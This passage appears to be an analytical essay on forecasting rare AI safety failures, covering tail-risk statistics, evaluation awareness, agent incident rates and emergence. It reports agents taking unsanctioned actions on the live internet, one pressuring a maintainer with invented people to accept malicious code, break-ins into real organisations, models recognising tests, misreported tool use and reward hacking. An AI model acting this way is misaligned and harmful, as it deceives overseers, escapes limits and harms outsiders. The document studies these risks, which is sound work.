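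They also trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger models reduced bias faster than variance. The researchers take this to mean that a model learns the right objective sooner than it learns to pursue it reliably. However, each model always took the same steps from a given starting point, so the variance came from using different starting points, whereas a chatbot can give different answers to the same question.

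Averaging several o4-mini answers to science questions reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers, as the theory predicts, and left bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging often won't work for a system that acts in the world, because the system can't undo an action and try again.

Their forecast that future failures will mostly be accidents goes beyond the evidence. They believe that the training objectives in their tests closely matched what people wanted, and they warn that bias could come to dominate where objectives are poorly specified. Reward hacking happens in that situation, and it is a consistent error. The evidence on attitudes comes from models' self-reports, and the models tested are several generations old.

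Error-incoherence is also a ratio of two totals, so a high value doesn't rule out consistent and serious failures on a few prompts. Still, it could have revealed the jump in the safety suite. Suppose failures on the 9,900 other prompts are random, with the newer model having a 2% chance of failing on each, and that it always fails on the same 90 dangerous prompts. Error-incoherence would drop from 97% to 67%, while the overall failure rate barely changed. This works only if the ordinary failures are inconsistent. If each model always failed on the same prompts, error-incoherence would be zero for both.

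### Scores near the ceiling

A score can also stay flat because it is already near its maximum. If the smallest model in a family passes almost every prompt in a safety test, scores will look flat across model sizes whether the larger models are much safer, equally safe or somewhat less safe.

The table applies the logistic function used for benchmark difficulty to show how much a ceiling can hide. It covers an invented series of models, each with underlying safety lower than the last by the same amount. The *margin* is a model's safety minus the difficulty of the easy prompts. The harder prompts are four units more difficult than the easy ones.

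| Model | Margin on easy prompts | Pass rate on easy prompts | Pass rate on harder prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 99.97% | 98% |
| 2 | 6 | 99.8% | 88% |
| 3 | 4 | 98% | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

On 1,000 easy prompts, the first model would fail about 0.3 times on average and the second 2.5 times, a difference few people would act on. The harder prompts would already show a 10-point drop. A developer with only the easy test would see three nearly level scores and then a sudden fall, even though safety had been declining steadily from the start.

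Huang and colleagues may have a real example of an average that hides abrupt changes in a few cases. Their safety score measures how well a model handles signs of acute risk, such as thoughts of suicide, without treating every sad remark as an emergency. The leading models averaged 9.60 out of 10. In 36 comparisons of models and groups of conversations, safety was never a model's weakest quality, while advice restraint was the weakest in 18. They attribute the gap between the two to developers training hard for safety. Their main chart of leading models omits safety as one of three qualities they call "ceiling-bound".

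The test's design makes a ceiling effect plausible but doesn't establish one. The conversations lasted three turns and covered subjects such as loneliness, grief and job loss. Huang and colleagues say they left out protocols for disclosures of suicidal thoughts, so many of the conversations may have involved little risk. The scale can register bad behaviour, since in one example a version of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that answered every message with the same refusal and crisis-line number scored 2 out of 10 for safety. The high average therefore suggests that the models do well in ordinary sad conversations, but it is weak evidence about how they would treat someone in danger.

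*CompanionBench* (2026), a test of AI companions, has a similar pattern. Across 28 systems, scores for boundaries and safety ranged only from 7.56 to 9.47, the narrowest spread of the ten capabilities tested, while scores for tolerating ambiguity ranged from 3.08 to 8.75. However, the lowest safety score isn't very close to the highest, and the narrow range could mean that the systems are about equally safe. Harder prompts would help to show whether they are or whether the scores hide differences, because hidden differences should widen the range as the prompts get harder.

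## Rare dangerous behaviour and the number of trials

Some failures are too rare to show up in a test, no matter how fine-grained the metric is. A model whose chance of such a failure on each use stays the same can still seem to break down suddenly when more people start using it.

Let p be the chance that one use of the model produces a failure, and n the number of uses. If the uses are independent, the chance that all of them go well is (1 - p)^n, so:

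chance of at least one failure = 1 - (1 - p)^n

The table takes p as 1 in 100,000, the rate in the earlier example of a model that helps to plan a mass poisoning.

| Uses | Chance of at least one failure | Average number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

The model will almost always get through a 1,000-query test without a failure but is almost certain to fail at least once in a million uses, although it is equally safe in both. This looks like a jump because the metric records only whether a failure has ever happened, whereas the average number of failures rises in proportion to use.

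### What a clean test rules out

If a test of n queries finds no failures, the 95% upper bound is the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with that result. At this rate, p, a test of n queries would find no failures only 5% of the time. Solving (1 - p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about -3.

A test of 1,000 queries with no failures is still consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, a developer would need about 300,000 queries without a failure.

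The 3/n bound also assumes that someone recognises every failure. If a monitor catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) searched about 700,000 ChatGPT responses for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed, more cautiously, that they would notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. This gave a detection threshold of about 2.9 per 100,000 responses, nearly seven times the 3/n bound.

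### The same question asked 10,000 times

Using a single p for every request is a simplification, because some requests are far more likely than others to produce a bad answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply the next time.

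Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a test can miss if it checks only one answer per request. They gave 313 harmful requests to five open models. For each request, they recorded the answer the model gave when it always picked the most likely next token, then sampled 10,000 answers with the usual randomness.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, likeliest tokens only | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
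|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged the answers, and its mistakes also accumulate over repeated trials. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to have produced a harmful answer. Olmo's result suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, because even if every flag on Olmo's answers were false, the false-alarm rate would be only about 1 in 50,000. At that rate, false alarms could explain 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percentage points, so most of the increase is probably real.

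Sampling 10,000 answers to every query is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activity to make it less likely to refuse, sample from the altered version, and count each harmful answer in proportion to how likely the original model was to give it:

estimate = (1/k) × sum over harmful answers of (probability under original model ÷ probability under altered model)

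Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and each was 2,000 times less likely under the original model. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 100 ÷ 2,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. Five hundred ordinary samples would probably have contained no harmful answers. In tests, this method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

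The method needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to estimate, without the weights, how often prompts from a stated distribution produce a severe behaviour.

### Extending a line from the ten worst queries

Even perfect estimates of the risk from each of 1,000 test queries don't show how risky the worst query among a million will be. Jones and colleagues forecast that risk from the test queries that came closest to causing a failure, even if none of them did.

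Q_p(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. For example, Q_p(100) is the level reached by the top 1% of queries. A 1,000-query test can measure Q_p(100) well and Q_p(1,000) roughly, but the tester has to forecast Q_p(100,000).

To do this, they convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = -log(-log p)

With natural logarithms, a probability of one in a million gives a score of -2.6, 1% gives -1.5 and 50% gives 0.4. Taking the logarithm twice spreads out the tiny probabilities while keeping the queries in the same order.

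If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, the forecast assumes that its logarithm follows a straight line among the highest scores:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n then gives the score that one query in n exceeds:

Q_ψ(n) = -(log n + b) / a

The paper mistakenly prints a minus sign before b in this last step. Converting the score back to a probability gives Q_p(n) = exp(-exp(-Q_ψ(n))).

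The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in large samples. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample tends towards a *Gumbel distribution*, whose upper tail produces this line. Jones and colleagues call their approach the Gumbel-tail method. The theory allows two other kinds of tail, but they expect this one because of an informal analogy with training, in which sampling more queries resembles taking more optimisation steps.

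In the invented example below, the first two rows come from a test of 1,000 queries and the rest come from the line. The score rises by 0.5 each time the queries become ten times rarer.

| Share of queries above this level | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | -2.2 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | -1.7 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | -1.2 | 4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | -0.7 | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | -0.2 | 29% |

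Jones and colleagues use the forecast to calculate three measures of risk:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. Their forecast is simply Q_p(n), so for 100,000 queries in the example it is 13%.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 4%, it is 1 in 10,000.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once. It equals 1 minus the product of (1 - p_i) over all the queries, where p_i is the elicitation probability of query i. If every p_i is the same, this is the formula at the start of the section.

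In the example, the average elicitation probability across all queries is about 1 in 40,000. Asking 1,000 queries once each would produce at least one failure about 2% of the time, while asking 100,000 would do so about 92% of the time. Aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is likely to produce a failure. If every query had an elicitation probability of 1 in 20,000, 100,000 of them would produce at least one failure more than 99% of the time.

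### How accurate the forecasts were

For the misuse tests, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. They measured how likely several of Anthropic's Claude models were to produce a particular harmful sentence in reply. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked the forecasts against samples of 10,000 to 90,000 others.

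They compared their method with a *log-normal* baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the test scores and uses the curve to estimate the extremes. The table shows the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was too high or too low by a factor of ten.

| Misuse forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
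| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict risk at 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the worst-query settings, including those with smaller tests, 72% of forecasts were that close. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

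For worst-query risk, 72% of forecasts were off by a factor of ten or less and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. Most of these errors probably concern very small probabilities, since the average difference between forecast and actual probability was below 0.02 in every setting. Confusing one in a trillion with one in a billion rarely matters, but the summary figures don't show how large the errors were where the risk was substantial.

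In a smaller experiment that came closer to real misuse, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key piece of harmful information. The average error in worst-query risk fell to 0.17 powers of ten, and 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

Jones and colleagues also tested for misaligned choices. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 system prompts, which are a developer's standing instructions to an assistant, and asked it questions with two possible answers, one of which would gain the model power, keep it running or copy it elsewhere. Their forecasts of the worst-case probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. When no prompt in the test had raised the probability of the misaligned answer above 50%, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, so the advantage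 was much smaller in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast. The researchers also warn that answers to multiple-choice questions might not match what a model does in open-ended work.

The simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than their tests. Jones and colleagues argue that going on to billions of queries requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic chart. But going from a 1,000-query test to a billion queries means extrapolating by a factor of a million, which is twice as far on a logarithmic scale as anything they checked.

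### When the line is wrong

The forecast is reliable only if the tail keeps its shape beyond the test and the test contains the same kinds of query as real use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) works out what happens when either condition fails.

Even with a perfectly straight tail, some error is unavoidable because the ten highest scores in a sample depend partly on luck. The usual way of fitting the line makes the forecast slightly too high on average, which fits with Jones's method underestimating the worst-query risk only 34% of the time. The forecast is also too high if the tail thins out beyond the test, and too low if the tail grows thicker.

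The worst case is a rare kind of query that the test happens to miss. If such queries make up a share r of all queries, the chance that a test of m queries contains none and a deployment of n queries contains at least one is:

(1 - r)^m × [1 - (1 - r)^n]

If r is 1 in 100,000, there is a 99% chance that the dangerous behaviour will be absent from a test of 1,000 queries but appear in a deployment of a million. In that case, the ten highest test scores all come from ordinary queries, and a line fitted to them gives no information about the queries that trigger the behaviour.

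Schwarzer and Niekum built this situation into a game in which a model had to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The forecast also failed on real user prompts marked as toxic, for which they measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. It was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

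This is much worse than underestimating 34% of the time. One likely reason is that Jones and colleagues generated their misuse queries for each topic from a single set of instructions, so the queries were probably more alike than real prompts are.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives more precise estimates of individual rare events and suggests using them as inputs to the Jones forecast. That would reduce the noise in the ten highest scores, but it can't add kinds of queries that are missing from the test.

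Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model so that its worst scores follow a line. Retraining cut the squared forecast error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. They acknowledge that a model might learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by leaking a password later in its reply. They checked over 8,000 sampled replies from one retrained model for such leaks and found none.

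### Users who change their wording

Jones and colleagues fixed the queries in their misuse tests in advance, so they didn't study users who adapt. Someone who wants a harmful answer can ask again or rephrase the question.

Rewording a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobia, they estimated Llama-3.1-8B's chance of a harmful answer at 1.3 in 10 million with the original wording and 28% with the most effective rewrite. A user repeating the original wording would need about five million attempts for an even chance of a harmful answer, while three attempts with the rewrite would give a 63% chance.

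That example was the most effective of 25 rewrites, so a typical rewording would have less effect. But an adaptive user also looks for the best wording and drops those that fail. The queries the model receives then depend on its earlier answers, so a random sample of first attempts no longer represents them.

### Models that can recognise a test

A larger test doesn't help if the model behaves better because it is being tested. Suppose a model fails on 1 in 1,000 requests it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 99% of test queries, its failure rate in the test is 1 in 100,000. A test of 300,000 queries with no failures would correctly bound the failure rate under test at 1 in 100,000, but the rate in real use would be 100 times higher. The Jones forecast would also be wrong, because it extrapolates from scores measured in the test.

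Williams and colleagues at OpenAI found that tests are easy to recognise. They asked GPT-5.2 to classify complete transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Tests were often recognisable by their format, for example when a prompt resembled an exam question.

A model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily act differently in one, and the evidence on whether models do so is less direct. In 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in alignment tests, GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a statement that it was under evaluation, compared with 0.018% of cases in real use. A monitoring model also judged that such thoughts affected GPT-5.2's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated use.

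One alternative to conventional tests is to simulate real use. Researchers take conversations that people had with an earlier model, remove its last reply and have the new model write one instead. They use the rate of misbehaviour in these replies to forecast the rate in real use. GPT-5.2 classified the simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real ones.

Over three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts correlated strongly with the rates after release (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). When a rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, though, it was no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Its largest error was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted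 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later observed 35.2. They attribute most of that error to differences between the simulation and the live system, which they expect they can fix.

Simulation makes the queries realistic, but it can still miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing it. Old conversations also can't show how people will use abilities that earlier models didn't have.

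### How often agents have exceeded their instructions

AI agents act over many steps with tools such as a web browser, so the natural unit for testing them is a *run*, one complete attempt at a task. Because runs are expensive, testers often have dozens of them, compared with thousands of queries in a chatbot test. Until 2026 there was little public data on how often agents harm outsiders during a run.

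The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives one such rate in its *Incident Report* (2026). In July 2026, it ran hacking exercises 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

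The behaviour occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. If each run had that chance independently, a 20-run test would miss the behaviour about 18% of the time, which is (1 - 0.082)^20. Because the count is small, true rates from about 4% to 15% would be compatible with it. A 20-run test would miss the behaviour 44% of the time at the lower rate and 4% at the higher.

The average also combines very different models. AISI attributes 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other nine affected runs were of Mythos 5.

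| Model | Runs | Affected runs | Rate | Chance that 20 runs show nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 56% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | Unknown |

The clean record of the other five models is weak evidence that they are safe. They had 44 runs between them, so the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 7% for the group. If the runs were evenly split, each model had about nine, and the bound for each model would be nearly 30%.

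These calculations treat the runs as independent, but they weren't. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them. AISI says the 19 actions arose mainly from one sustained line of activity. This makes the 18% figure unreliable. Suppose the 122 runs had come in six batches of about 20, and one agent's activity had set off all ten cases within a single batch. A tester who ran only one batch would have had an 83% chance of seeing no cases and a 17% chance of seeing them in about half the runs.

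The 8.2% rate also doesn't estimate how often these models would do such things for ordinary customers, because the test conditions were unusual. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to wrongly believe that it had to go beyond its scope to solve the task. AISI is also unsure to what extent the agents thought the people they targeted were part of the exercise.

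According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. That is about 4 per 100,000 runs, nearly 2,000 times lower than AISI's figure.

AISI's rate counts attempts, most of which failed, while Anthropic's counts actual break-ins. AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose, whereas Anthropic's evaluations were supposed to be isolated. Like AISI, Anthropic ran the models without the filters and monitoring it uses for public releases. Four of the six Anthropic runs with break-ins affected the same organisation, so there may have been only three independent events. On that count, the rate would be about 2 per 100,000, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.4 to 6.

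Anthropic began its review on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken into another company during a test. The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents dated from April (Willison, 2026). Anyone applying the 3/n rule to Anthropic's runs in June would have counted no break-ins, because nobody had looked for them yet.

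## Whether a smooth underlying trend makes an abrupt failure predictable

Better scoring and larger tests remove some surprises, but not necessarily all of them. Rylan Schaeffer, lead author of the 2023 paper that called emergence a mirage, made a stronger claim in Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023). He said that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, might still have huge consequences, "but if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming".

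A smooth underlying trend gives useful warning of an abrupt failure only if testers know before the jump which measure to watch and at what level harm begins, and if the trend in smaller models or earlier checkpoints predicts the results of models left out of the fit. Even then, the forecast reduces the danger only if someone acts on it.

### Steepness depends on the units

Suppose five models attempt a ten-step task in which a single wrong step ruins the result. The table describes each model in four ways, assuming every step is equally hard and errors are independent.

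| Model | Chance of getting a step right | Loss per step | Average correct steps before an error, on an endless task | Chance of completing all ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.69 | 1.0 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.51 | 1.5 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 70% | 0.36 | 2.3 | 2.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 0.22 | 4.0 | 11% |
| 5 | 90% | 0.11 | 9.0 | 35% |

The chance per step rises evenly. The loss falls by a little less each time, which looks like a slowdown, while the number of correct steps before an error grows faster each time. The chance of completing the task stays near zero and then rises sharply. Anyone who knows one column can calculate the other three, so they all contain the same information. Such conversions are called *monotone* because they change the spacing between scores but either keep their order or, as with loss, reverse it.

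Someone can always find a scale on which a finite series of rising scores looks smooth. Relabelling the lowest score as 1, the next as 2 and so on produces a straight line. Finding a smooth measure after a jump is therefore weak evidence that anyone could have predicted the jump, unless there was already a reason to choose that measure before it happened.

An exactly flat score stays flat in any units, and no continuous conversion can fill a real gap between two groups of models. The two clusters of random seeds in the Harvard addition experiment are an example of such a gap.

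The table also shows why graded measures are useful. If testers could measure the last column exactly, they could take the tenth root of each score and recover the even progress in the first column. But the weakest model would probably score zero on a 100-question test, and the tenth root of zero is zero. The per-step score helps mainly because testers can measure it accurately in weak models, and only secondarily because it is smooth.

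### Choosing the measure before the jump

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines why researchers can forecast a model's loss on general text much better than its benchmark scores. The study tested five families of open models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, it measured how closely the score tracked the computation used in training, at each stage of converting the model's probabilities into a mark.

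On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the rank correlation between computation and the log probability of the correct answer exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Converting log probabilities to probabilities did not change the correlation, because the conversion preserves their order. Dividing the probability of the correct answer by the total for all the options then cut the share of questions above 0.75 to about 40%, and marking each answer as right or wrong reduced it further.

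The Brier score, which had removed the LaMDA jumps in 2023, did not restore the lost relationship. Like accuracy, it depends on how the model spreads its probability over the wrong options, and that spread changes irregularly as models grow.

| Model | Task A: correct answer | Task A: strongest wrong answer | Task B: correct answer | Task B: strongest wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2% | 5% | 2% | 5% |
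| Medium | 6% | 9% | 6% | 15% |
| Large | 18% | 12% | 18% | 45% |

The probability of the correct answer triples from each model to the next on both tasks, but the large model gets only task A right. A tester who tracked only that probability would see two identical smooth curves and couldn't tell which task's accuracy was about to jump. Wei and colleagues' 2022 paper on emergence contains a real case, in which the log probabilities of correct and incorrect answers rose together until a little over 10^22 training operations, then separated.

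A better measure for these tasks is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the correct answer and that of its strongest rival. On task A it rises from -0.92 to -0.41, and a straight line through those two values reaches +0.10 at the large model, correctly predicting the switch. On task B it stays at -0.92. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest a similar approach, fitting a separate trend to each wrong answer on each question. They found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers tend to rise together, but with a spread of several orders of magnitude, and they left open whether such trends can be extrapolated accurately. They also measured correlations among existing models, without forecasting a held-out one.

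Sometimes even the loss can't be used to predict an abrupt change. In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak discusses an example from his research with colleagues on *parities*, tasks in which a network must learn whether the number of 1s among certain input bits is odd or even. Both the error rate and the loss dropped abruptly, while the network's weights on the relevant bits grew more gradually. The researchers could track those weights because they had set the task and knew which bits mattered, but a developer worried about an unknown ability wouldn't know what to track.

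For alignment, one proposal is to write examples of deception or power-seeking and measure the probability small models assign to them, long before any model would produce them unprompted. But larger models assign higher probability to coherent text of every kind. If a model becomes ten times more likely to write a particular lie and ten times more likely to write the honest alternative, the rising curve for the lie shows only that the model writes better. Comparing the two probabilities, as Nadaf's margin does, avoids mistaking this improvement for a growing tendency to lie.

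### Predicting models left out of the fit

Forecasters usually go from computation to benchmark scores in two steps, which Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, write as:

loss ≈ α × compute^(-β) + γ

score ≈ a × σ(b × (loss - l₀)) + c

The first line is a scaling law, with α, β and γ fitted to the data. In the second, σ is the logistic function, l₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway up its rise, b sets how steep the rise is, a sets its height, and c sets its starting level.

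l₀ is hard to estimate from models whose scores haven't begun to improve. Suppose, for simplicity, that the score runs from 0% to 100% and b is -10. Three small models have losses of 3.0, 2.8 and 2.6. If l₀ is 2.0, their true scores are all below 0.3%. If l₀ is 1.8, they are all below 0.04%. A 100-question test would most likely give three zeros in either case. Yet for a larger model with a loss of 1.9, the predicted score is 73% if l₀ is 2.0 and 27% if it is 1.8. Even with a perfect loss forecast, the tester would not know whether the next model will mostly succeed or mostly fail.

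Results on real models are mixed. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data to see how often suitably transformed task scores follow a straight line against the training loss. The fit was close in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setting could completely change the trend. Some other curve might fit better, but a forecaster would have to choose it before seeing the larger models.

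Forecasts work best when little changes except scale. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, accuracy often follows a simple power law in training computation under controlled conditions, but under realistic conditions noisy metrics, emergent abilities and differences between training pipelines frequently break the pattern. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that a given training loss corresponds to the same capability even when the model's size, architecture or tokenizer changes, as long as the training data stay fixed. This would be a solid basis for forecasting if developers kept their data fixed between generations, but they rarely do. They also train models further after the first stage, and *Small-Scale Experiments* describes how the difficulties add up over several stages.

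Truong and colleagues provide the most encouraging evidence. They used the logistic model of ability and difficulty that underlies Epoch's index, but gave each question its own difficulty. They estimated each model's ability from the probability it assigned to the correct options, and found that ability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training computation. Their data covered 25 mixtures of training text, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

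They then used smaller models to predict which of two data mixtures would produce the better billion-parameter model, asking each new model only 50 questions per benchmark. The method matched or beat the alternatives on seven benchmarks. It found no usable trend on the other three (BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande). The researchers attribute this to the questions being too similar in difficulty.

They also split each benchmark into easier and harder questions, measured ability on the easier ones, and predicted the whole scaling curve on the harder ones without looking at the models' answers to them. The predictions were close. The method also worked across benchmarks, such as from ARC Easy to ARC Challenge. Safety testers want to do something similar, predicting success at hard tasks from performance on easy ones.

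The method worked because the researchers had already estimated how hard the harder questions were, using the answers of models trained on five of the mixtures. No such estimates exist for a task that no model has come close to doing, and Truong and colleagues accept that their method applies only to established benchmarks. Predicting which mixture will do better is also easier than predicting by how much, and a billion parameters is small by current standards.

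### Where harm begins

Even a precise forecast of a graded score doesn't show what level is dangerous. Barak compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply as the jump height passes one metre. A coach who knows the hurdle's height and the athlete's progress can predict roughly when that will happen. Barak thinks we lack that information for many real tasks.

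Barak's argument is about tasks that need several steps, especially reasoning, where one mistake can ruin the steps that follow. We may not know how to break such a task into simpler, predictable parts until someone has solved it. Someone might therefore predict the exact loss of a model trained with N operations and still not know which tasks it would solve that a model trained with a tenth as many couldn't. Barak accepts that many curves stop looking abrupt under another metric, but he concludes that emergence isn't entirely a mirage.

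This strengthens the case for harsh metrics, because a thief who completes nine of the ten steps in a bank transfer steals nothing. But some harm does follow a graded measure. If a model's scam messages deceive 3% of recipients instead of 2%, losses rise by about half.

Barak's simple version also assumes that one mistake ends the attempt, but a real attacker may be able to try again. The weakest model in the ten-step example gets each step right half the time, so it has a 0.1% chance of completing all ten in a single attempt. If it can start again from the beginning 20 times, the chance rises to 2%. If it can see when a step has failed and has five tries at each one, each step has a 97% chance of success, and the chance of completing all ten is 73%.

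The three cases use the same model but differ in whether the target locks out an intruder after a failure and whether the intruder can tell that a step has failed. The level at which harm begins therefore depends partly on the world outside the model, and it can change without any new training. For a deceptive system, it also depends on how much the system values success, as in Steinhardt's example.

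### Capability levels as triggers

A developer either adds a safeguard or doesn't, so its safety rules have to turn graded evidence into a yes-or-no decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, does this with named levels. In the 2025 version, a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. One way to reach Critical is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

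OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) describes the model as the company's first launch treated as High in cybersecurity, a level applied as a precaution. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and paused internal work on it that didn't meet stronger controls, according to Reuters in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* (2026).

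The move from one level to the next took about seven months, but that doesn't show that hacking skill jumped. The levels are thresholds on a continuous range, so a steadily improving series of models would also cross from one to the next on a particular day. The Epoch index rose by about 8 points between GPT-5.4 Pro in March and Astra in September, close to its usual pace, but it covers general ability and might not show a jump in hacking alone. The change of level had practical effects whether or not hacking skill rose smoothly.

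A developer that acts on what it can't rule out will act earlier than one that acts on its best estimate. Suppose harm begins at 60 on some scale and a test can be wrong by 8 points in either direction. A model that scores 55 is probably below the limit, so a rule based on the best estimate would let it through, although its true level could be 63. A rule that applies whenever the developer can't rule out 60 would take effect at a score of 52.

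A smooth trend lets a developer add a further margin. If each new model gains 5 points, a developer that wants safeguards ready before it trains the next one should act at a score of 47, because a model just below that could really be at 55, and its successor at 60. Predictability is useful in this way only if all three conditions hold. If the next model gains 15 points, or if harm really begins at 50, the margin is too small.

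### What the sharp left turn debate depends on

Stanford HAI's article says that people sometimes call emergent properties "sharp left turns" because of the shape of the graph. Soares used the term for a failure of alignment to generalise, and he argued from human evolution, not from benchmark curves. Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic therefore does not undermine his main argument, although it weakens one reason others might give for expecting the leap in capabilities that he also predicts.

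Byrnes's version of the concern depends even less on a sudden jump. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he argues that open-ended progress requires generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on them. For example, mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, because they can judge for themselves which ideas make sense. When he wrote, he thought that publicly available AI models did not have this combination of abilities to any significant degree.

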